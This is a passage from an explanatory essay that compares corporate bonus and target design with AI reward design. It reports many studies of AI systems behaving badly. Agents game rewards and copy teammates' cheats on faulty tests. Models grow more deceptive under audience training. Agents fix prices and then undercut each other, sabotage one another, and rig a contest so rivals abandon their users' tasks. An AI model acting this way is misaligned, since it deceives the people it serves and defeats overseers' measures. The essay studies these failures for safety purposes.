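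Some kinds of manipulation remain possible even when the average is fixed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to earn a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards to earn the point if the other side wins. With or without the swap, White's victory is the rewarded outcome half the time, so the process is not riggable. But the agent will still make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

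The researchers solve this by basing the reward on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose an agent must maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. It could write in a reward that is easy to maximise. It would gain nothing by doing so if it instead had to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on.

The experiment compared the two kinds of agent in a small grid, with the parents in different squares and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. The mother's answer counted as correct.

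| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its true reward | True reward of the agent with the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother, then back for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

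The second row most resembles a manager avoiding a conversation about her target. As long as the agent asks nobody, its reward remains an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, and half of the banker's 10 points is 5, which is more than the 1 point a doctor can earn in full.

The fix requires someone to define in advance what would have happened without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The fix also ties people to the wishes they would have had without the AI, even if they are glad to have changed their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight ways of defining alignment when an AI system can change what people want. Each one either might allow undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

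### Standards that describe the world

Designers face a similar choice when they want a robot to do its job without causing needless damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties of this form:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The number β sets how heavily side effects count. The standard for measuring them is a baseline state, and the simplest choice is the state in which the agent started. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a customer was about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt, which would have been an irreversible change. Under several penalties that used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

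A designer can penalize an agent for making the world different from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase that would break when it reached the end of a belt, and gave the agent 50 points for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. If the penalty were 1 point a step and 15 steps remained, leaving the vase safe would earn 50 − 15 = 35 points, while putting it back on the belt to break would earn nearly 50. In the experiment, many versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect its reward and put the vase back.

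A third baseline, called stepwise inaction, compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. Each change counts once, when the agent makes it, so the agent has no later penalty to avoid by undoing the rescue. In its basic form, this baseline misses delayed harm. An agent that puts a vase on the belt gets no penalty at that moment because the vase is still whole, and none when the vase breaks because doing nothing at that step would not have saved it. Projecting the results of acting and of doing nothing forward in time solves this, and with that change the agent avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in the sushi and vase tests.

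With the stepwise baseline, the agent is still not penalized for harm that inaction would also cause. If it is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent is not penalized for spilling the coffee. A better default would be to keep following the road, but a designer would have to specify a suitable default for every kind of task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) uses a baseline to filter out harm that the agent did not cause, and it also leaves the choice of baseline to the designer.

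### How far Jensen's rule carries over

Jensen would let a bonus line change over the years if the person being paid could not influence it. That rule is sound for trained systems too. Reference answers from a frozen model satisfy it, and so does a reward based on what someone would have written if the agent had never run.

The rule is stricter than ordinary training requires. GRPO sets the standard from the model's own results, which Jensen warned companies against doing with their managers, yet the model gains nothing by holding back. This is because a training method can leave the next round out of its calculations, whereas a company can't stop its managers from caring about next year's bonus.

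Keeping the standard out of the learner's reach is also not sufficient by itself. The agent that put the vase back was judged against what would have happened without it, which it could not change. The problem came from how its reward depended on that standard. Under linear pay, a fixed standard doesn't affect the incentive, but a penalty on distance from the standard is lowest when the world matches it exactly. An agent that can't change such a standard therefore gains by changing the world to match it.

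Jensen's protection also lasts longer than the protection that comes from short episodes, because a performer who can't influence the standard can't lower it, whatever she plans. A standard that follows performance is harmless only while nothing gives weight to its later effects, and this can change even when the rewards don't. Krueger and colleagues changed their learners' behaviour without altering any rewards. A developer who starts training on longer episodes, or selecting among versions of a model by their users' ratings, should therefore check again whether a moving standard is still safe.

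## What happens when AI agents are scored against one another?

Separate agents can affect each other, unlike the eight answers from one model that GRPO compares. An agent whose standard depends on its rivals' results can gain by making them do worse. It can also copy their methods or come to an agreement with them.

### Opponents that improve with the learner

In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. A chess program that beats a fixed opponent in 99% of games learns little from the results, because almost every game ends the same way. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time no matter how strong it becomes.

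Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, credit self-play with superhuman programs for backgammon, Go and StarCraft. The method suits such games because their rules define winning. Winning at Go is exactly what the designers want the program to do, so the measure has no flaw to exploit. Two opponents also have no reason to collude, because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

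A learner that always wins half its games gives no sign of whether it is improving. Researchers therefore often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players have ratings of *R*_A and *R*_B, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Elo ratings use the same S-shaped curve as reward models, on a different scale, to turn the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of games. Beating a strong opponent raises a player's rating more than beating a weak one, which is why *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) uses Elo to rank race-strategy programs and choose their opponents.

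### Rivals that find flaws in the rules

The rules of a simulated world may differ from those its designers had in mind. Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite, and neither team earned points for using the objects.

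After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to jump in. The hiders then learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move. The researchers expected the contest to end at that point. But by 380 million games, the seekers had found a flaw in the simulator that let an agent move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. A seeker would climb a locked ramp onto a box, hold on to the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

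The hiders had a reason to block this exploit because it lost them points. Competition can make agents block one another's exploits, while a lone agent gaming a fixed test has no rival to stop it. But competition also rewards agents for finding new exploits, and a rival resists only those that hurt it and that it can counter. Even after the hiders learned to lock the boxes, teams of one or two often ran out of time to do so. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders flee the play area behind boxes, and they left preventing such behaviour to future research.

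Like AI agents scored against one another, executives who publish damaging information about their peers look for rivals' weaknesses. But investors may find that information useful, while an agent's trick of riding a box across a room is useful only in a faulty simulator.

### Competing for an audience

Advertisers, politicians and people who post on social media compete for approval, and no rule ensures that the best message wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win such contests. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages on the same subject. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the message that most of them preferred.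 In the version of the method shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
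| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. The gains in popularity were probably real, at least in sales, where human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

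Success and deception did not always rise together. Llama's posts became more popular and less deceptive, while Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain.

Training on the majority's choice can magnify a small advantage. Suppose an invented detail raises each person's chance of choosing a pitch from 50% to 56%. If 20 people choose independently and a coin toss settles ties, that pitch wins about 70% of the time. The audience saw only the messages, so nothing penalised the invention, just as peer comparison doesn't penalise a manager for reporting a false sale.

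This doesn't show that competition caused more deception than an absolute score would have. During training, both messages came from the same model, so the model had no independent rival to deceive, harm or copy. El and Zou also didn't train a comparison model on absolute ratings from the same audience, such as scores out of ten. Invented details might have raised those ratings just as much.

Competition doesn't always favour dishonest or harmful agents. In *RLRF* (2025), agents rewrote documents to rank highly in search results. An agent trained on the rankings beat its untrained rivals and stayed more faithful to the original text. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten agents chose posts to earn points on a social network. The two agents that chose the most harmful posts finished last, and nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices, because the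 scoring penalised posts that moderators removed. The agents kept choosing harmful posts even after being penalised.

A fair judge also made agents less aggressive and boastful in *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), whereas a biased judge encouraged flattery. Increasing the group from four agents to ten made no significant difference, perhaps because the agents were competing for a judge's approval and, unlike companies with relative pay, had no peer average to lower.

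### Copying a colleague who got away with it

Agents in a team can often see one another's work, and cheating can spread this way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. Some could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

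The table shows how often one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated in different versions of the experiment.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

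The first agents to cheat had no example to copy. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated, mainly because they were told that the system would accept code if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were told this, 30 of 68 cheated. Having six honest teammates whose programs had all failed also raised the rate, from zero to 14%.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%.

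Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not mark any code as accepted. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% cheated after three rounds. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

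People also follow a rule less reliably after seeing others win approval for breaking it. Agents can copy an exploit more easily than most employees can, because the record contains working code. Sharing figures openly may help colleagues spot gaming, but Vaid's results suggest that sharing methods can spread it unless someone checks the work before accepting it. He recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

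None of these agents earned a reward for beating its teammates, so the experiments don't show how relative scoring would affect copying. But a peer standard could make honest work look worse once cheating had spread. Suppose an agent that cheats scores 1, an honest agent that fails scores 0, and each of 16 agents receives its score minus the average of the other fifteen. An honest agent receives 0 if nobody cheats and −0.93 if 14 of the others do. Switching to cheating would still gain it one point, as under a fixed standard, but its low relative score could look like evidence that it is doing the job badly. A developer who kept only above-average agents would then keep the ones that cheat.

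### Twenty-seven entries in one contest

Developers compete on relative scores too. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, anyone can ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into a score much like an Elo rating, and a high ranking attracts customers and press coverage.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. A sales manager could do the same in a contest by entering 27 teams and withdrawing all but the best one.

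Choosing which score to publish helps a developer even when the versions are equally good, because some get luckier votes. As an experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The site's operator, LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. The margins were about 20 points each, so the gap was ordinary noise. But if the margin is a 95% range, the luckiest of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high, and the developer could publish that score.

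The two sides disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues put it at roughly 100 points for ten versions in one simulation, but elsewhere in their text they give about 50 points for 20. These figures depend on how widely they let the simulated versions vary. LMArena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena's site.

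Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a model's rank, but not the effect of its real appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". If voters like a chatty style more than a correct answer, a model designed to please them will keep its rank however many people vote.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy in force in April 2026, pre-release scores are preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. If the released model differs from the one tested for an early listing, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released one. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Developers may still test several versions privately without having to publish the scores. Singh and colleagues had asked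 for every score to be public and for a strict limit on private tests, such as three at a time. The changes should reduce the benefit of a lucky score, but developers can still use private tests to learn what voters like.

### Collusion and sabotage

Many studies show that AI agents can collude, but few test whether relative scoring makes collusion more likely. Most experiments have told agents to maximise their own profit. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that had cost them all the same. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and when they didn't, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) also cites research in which reinforcement learning produced collusive prices without any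 instruction to collude.

Agents can break the agreements they make with one another. In a simulated vending-machine contest run by the testing company Andon Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that had cost them $1.50. It then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026).

Those prices help show what relative scoring might change. Suppose two sellers compete for 100 customers. All the customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match.

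| Prices charged by A and B | Profits of A and B | A's profit minus B's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.15 and $2.15 | $32.50 and $32.50 | $0 |
| $1.51 and $1.51 | $0.50 and $0.50 | $0 |
| $2.14 and $2.15 | $64 and $0 | $64 |

Two sellers who want profit earn far more by agreeing on a price of $2.15 than by fighting a price war. If each cares only about its lead over the other, the agreement is worth nothing to either, but undercutting is still worth $64. Relative scoring should therefore discourage price-fixing between two agents but encourage each to harm the other. With three agents, two could still work together against the third.

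The fruit pickers colluded under relative pay because working more slowly saved them effort. An AI agent doesn't have that reason to slow down unless its training penalises effort, for instance by giving long answers lower scores. But companies in cartels also use relative pay for their executives, so it evidently doesn't make collusion impossible, though executives earn money in other ways too, and a cartel can punish a member who cheats.

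Removing the incentive may not end collusion that has already begun. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that pairs of agents usually kept approving each other's unchecked work after learning that the reward for it had stopped.

There is even less evidence on sabotage. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon began damaging one another's work and locking each other out. They did this because only one of them could finish its task, not because they were competing for a score. Newer models often recovered, and 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The manager with the idle crane faced a milder version of the same conflict.

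Some of the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by holding a contest to see which language ran the program fastest or best. The agent using Rust, which is known for its speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. Managers negotiating a budget similarly try to influence the standard, although this agent was trying to choose the measure itself. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set them.

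## Is a reachable target safer than open-ended improvement?

Beyond Budgeting removes fixed targets partly because people stop when they reach them. A manager who has reached her bonus cap defers any further profit to next year, but a team that has agreed only to keep improving against its peers has no number to stop at. Some AI safety researchers, by contrast, want systems that stop at a good enough result, because the harder a system pursues a flawed measure, the further that measure can drift from what its designers wanted.

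The two groups make different assumptions about the measure. If a branch's profit reflects its worth at every level, more profit always helps the bank, and a manager who stops at her target gives up profit she could have earned. If the measure is reliable only up to a point, effort to raise it beyond that point may do harm.

### When more training makes answers worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the curve that later work on overoptimisation starts from. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, as Wolf and colleagues later did. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose, levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

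They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3 units, called nats. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-*n* sampling, in which a program generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most:

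best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α sets how fast true quality improves at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Under best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

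Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A policy that raises the proxy by 2 points then gains only 1 point of true quality on average, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues blamed the fall mainly on answers that no longer resembled the proxy's training examples.

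Larger proxy models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. Larger policies gained less from the training but overoptimised by about the same amount, although the researchers compared only two sizes. They warned that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that are.

### How far is too far?

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on pairs of answers. It used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. The effect of model size remains unclear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimises less than one with 1 billion under these direct methods, but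 also that more capable agents often exploit misspecified rewards.

The main recent advance concerns how the safe amount of optimisation depends on data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived the greatest improvement a policy can achieve from *M* comparisons if its KL divergence may not exceed *K*:

greatest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

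They compare the problem to picking the best item from a random sample. The best of 10,000 normally distributed values is, on average, only about 1.5 times as far above the mean as the best of 100. Likewise, by this formula, a developer who collects 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) can justify only about twice the KL budget and expect about 40% more improvement. Letting the budget grow faster than log *M* risks overoptimising.

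Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. With the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. But √*M* explained only 80.3%, which is good evidence that the returns to data diminish very quickly. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a new policy, so the test doesn't measure any effects that training might add.

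*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes the case for stopping at a target much further, arguing that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective defined by outcomes tends towards catastrophe. In the paper's model, nearly all possible outcomes are worthless to people, and a designer can convey only limited information about the exceptions. Mistakes in a weak agent's objective do little damage because the agent can't reach strange outcomes. But a very capable agent can reach whichever outcome scores highest, and the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information to make that outcome safe.

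Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it could hardly get a change accepted, let alone damage the grid. The proof applies to agents that fully maximise one fixed objective, not to cases where developers keep correcting the reward during training or reward an agent's actions directly instead of their outcomes.

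### Choosing from the top of ordinary behaviour

A satisficing agent looks for an action that is good enough, not necessarily the best one. But many actions may be good enough, including dangerous ones. For instance, an agent told to earn at least $1,000 could meet that target by building a second agent that earns as much as possible.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more exact version called quantilisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser chooses an action in three steps:

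1. Start with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is.
2. Rank the actions by the proxy reward.
3. Pick at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the ordinary weights.

Suppose one ordinary action in 1,000 causes a disaster. In the worst case, the proxy overrates all the disastrous actions, so they all fall within the top 1%. They then make up 0.1% out of 1%, and a quantiliser with *q* = 1% causes a disaster one time in ten. In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so:

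expected harm ≤ (ordinary expected harm) / *q*

An ordinary expected harm of 0.001 therefore becomes at most 0.1. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may choose a disastrous action every time.

The same arithmetic limits the good a quantiliser can do. If one ordinary attempt in 10,000 would solve a problem, a quantiliser with *q* = 1% solves it at most one time in 100. People who want AI to find cures that no human would think of may consider this too restrictive.

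The bound also weakens when an agent quantilises each step of a long task separately. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each with an independent chance of one in 1,000 under ordinary behaviour, so that the disaster happens one time in a billion. With *q* = 1%, each step may become 100 times as likely, so the disaster may become a million times as likely. An agent that quantilises over whole plans avoids this multiplication, but it needs a distribution of ordinary plans. Taylor found that standard quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

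A quantilizer's safety depends on its starting distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a designer must be able to sample from this distribution many times without getting a bad action, and that nobody knows how to write such a distribution down. The essay suggests training a model to imitate people instead. That seems feasible with today's language models, although a model that imitates people will also imitate some of their fraud and carelessness.

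Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found a less obvious weakness in the bound, which assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. If it can, ordinary actions that turn out better than the proxy predicted may offset harm in the average and hide it. When true performance can exceed the proxy by up to *c*, the guarantee worsens by *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With *q* at 1% and *c* at 0.01, it worsens by 0.99, almost ten times the original limit of 0.1.

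Carey also tried quantilisation on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people performing each one. Agents trained to maximise the proxy gamed it every time. One was meant to hop forward but earned its reward for leaning forward, so it fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilisers were neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand recordings, so they only approximated the theory's rule.

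### Weak pay for work that is hard to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) helped to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a worker who divides her attention between tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill basic skills, and the paper showed when that fear would be justified.

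Suppose a builder is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage. The homeowner asks him to spend 20 hours on keeping to schedule, which she can measure, and 20 on careful finishing, which she can't. If she adds a bonus for keeping to schedule, an hour of finishing tires him as much as an hour spent on the schedule but earns him less. In the model, he moves all his time to the schedule, however small the bonus. If a house without careful finishing is worth nothing to her, the best bonus is zero, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Real builders would probably shift their time more gradually, so a small bonus might be worth paying.

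Weak incentives can reduce both gaming and neglect, and may have done so in organizations that adopted Beyond Budgeting. But fixed pay works only if workers do something useful without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point.

A language model has a rough equivalent. Before reinforcement learning, it has usually learned from human examples to give reasonable answers, and a weak incentive leaves more of that behaviour in place. But simply shrinking the reward doesn't weaken the incentive. Cutting every reward to a tenth makes the training steps smaller without changing which policy earns the most, and GRPO's division by the spread cancels even that. The reward has to compete with something, usually a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

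objective = expected reward − λ × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

The policy that maximises this multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is its reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose an exploit originally appears in one answer in 1,000 and earns 2 points more than any other answer. It will then appear in about 0.7% of answers if λ is 1, and in about 75% if λ is 0.25.

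Quantilisation and a KL penalty both keep a policy near ordinary behaviour, but KL divergence is an average and doesn't limit each action separately. If a policy raises the frequency of an exploit from one in a million to one in ten and otherwise behaves as before, its KL divergence is only about 1.1 nats. A quantiliser with *q* = 1% can have a divergence of up to 4.6 nats, but it would use that exploit in at most one in 10,000 answers.

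### Penalties that also block improvement

A KL penalty limits real improvements as well as exploits. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence. It acted like early stopping, though they cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) asked whether any penalty could separate real improvement from gaming the reward. In four small simulated tasks, they trained a safe policy that stopped learning early, a policy that gamed the reward, and a policy that learned from the true reward. They then looked for a penalty on distance from the safe policy under which the policy that learned from the true reward would rank above the other two.

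Sometimes no penalty weight λ makes the better policy score highest. Suppose the safe policy earns 10 points at distance 0, the better policy earns 14 at distance 4, and the gaming policy earns 30 at distance 5. If each unit of distance subtracts λ points, the better policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 1, but beats the gaming one only if λ is above 16.

The table shows how often a suitable penalty existed across ten runs. The ranges cover two ways of measuring distance.

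| Task | Policies that choose smoothly among actions | Policies that nearly always take the top action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a box | 0% | 40–60% |
| Avoiding a forbidden square when unsupervised | 100% | 40–50% |
| Watering tomatoes | 0% | 0–30% |
| Collecting diamonds, not rocks | 0% | 0% |

A penalty strong enough to reject gaming often rejected the real improvement too. Opryshko and colleagues compared finished policies and did not train new ones with the penalty, though such training might have produced something in between. They were also arguing for their own method, which predicts how learning from each new experience would change the policy and rejects the experience if the agent currently estimates that the change would lower its reward. That method did about as well as training on the true reward, but it needs early data free of gaming and can't reject an exploit that the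 agent already values.

Developers can instead weaken the incentive only where they distrust the reward. Economists do something similar with noisy measures. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when tasks don't compete for attention, the best bonus for each is:

bonus rate = (value of extra effort) / (1 + *ra*σ²)

Here *r* is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, *a* is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If *ra* is 1, a noise variance of 1 halves the bonus and a variance of 9 cuts it to a tenth.

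*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the weight of a reward wherever several value estimates or simulated human annotators disagree. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple simulated worlds and robot tasks. The method relies on rewards being most wrong where disagreement is greatest, so it misses any bias that all the annotators share.

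### Knowing when to stop

Developers can also limit optimisation by stopping it. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a computer-security task whose success a program could check. They tried four rewards and tested each version of the model on scenarios kept out of training.

| Reward | Best success on unseen scenarios | Success after 1,000 steps |
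| --- | --- | --- |
| Success only | 88% (step 200) | 83% |
| Success, plus a bonus for using fewer turns | 90% (step 400) | 75% |
| Success, plus a small bonus for using less time | 90% (step 300) | 87% |
| Success, plus both bonuses | 87% (step 200) | 79% |

Success on the training scenarios stayed high throughout. Normann and colleagues concluded that all four models had overfitted, meaning they had learned details of the training scenarios that didn't apply elsewhere. Models trained with the bonus for fewer turns apparently learned a shortcut as well, since they often tried familiar solutions before looking for evidence that they would work.

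Each figure comes from 100 attempts, and picking the best of ten versions makes the peak look higher than it was, so the falls of 3 and 5 points could be chance. The fall from 90% to 75% is less likely to be. A success could earn up to 1 extra point for using fewer turns but only 0.1 for taking less time, and the researchers did not vary these weights. The better result with the time bonus could therefore reflect a better measure or a weaker incentive.

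Early stopping avoids many of the problems that Beyond Budgeting sees in fixed targets. The developer decides when to stop training, using results the model never trains on, and the reward contains no target figure. A manager who knows her bonus cap can plan around it, but ordinary training gives a model no incentive to plan around the stopping point.

Stopping too soon hurts performance, however. In three simulated robot tasks, Opryshko and colleagues' safe policy, which had stopped learning early, did much worse than agents that kept learning.

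### Putting the target in the reward

A designer can instead put the stopping point into the reward itself, for example by giving 1 point for any score of at least 80 and 0 for anything lower. This works like Jensen's bonus hurdle, and it can distort a learner's behaviour even if the learner can't move results from one task to another. Suppose one policy always scores 75, while another scores 50 half the time and 90 the other half. The steady policy has the higher average score, 75 against 70, but it never reaches 80. The erratic policy does so half the time, so training favours it.

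In a long episode, an agent can also abandon a task whose threshold it is sure to miss and spend its time on the next one, much as a manager who will miss this year's target may book extra losses now to make next year's easier to reach. A reward that levels off gradually, like the sigmoid that Fu and colleagues used, has no sudden jump for the agent to exploit, though it still favours steady results over variable ones where the curve flattens.

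A threshold is more likely to encourage exploits when honest work can't reach it. Suppose a program that doesn't exploit the tests scores 85 and one that exploits a flaw in them scores 100. Both would meet a threshold of 80, but only the second would meet a threshold of 90.

| Reward | Honest program | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score itself | 85 | 100 |
| 1 point for scoring at least 80 | 1 | 1 |
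| 1 point for scoring at least 90 | 0 | 1 |

With the threshold at 80, the exploit has no advantage over the honest program, so even a small penalty for unusual behaviour would favour the honest one. At 90, only the exploit earns anything. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that models cheated more readily when honest success was rare. But a low threshold doesn't remove an exploit that a model already uses, since the exploit still earns full marks. It also gives a model that scores 85 no incentive to reach 95 honestly. Beyond Budgeting began with the same complaint about fixed targets.
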